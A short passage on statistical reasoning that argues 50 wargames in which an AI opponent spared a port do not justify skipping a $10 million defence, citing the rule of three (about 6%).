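Using the AI's restraint as a reason to save the $10 million would take far better evidence. Even if Red had left the port alone in all 50 games, its chance of targeting the port could plausibly be as high as about 6% (3 ÷ 50, by a standard rule of thumb), which is still above the threshold. That limit would apply only to the AI, and the neighbour might behave differently.
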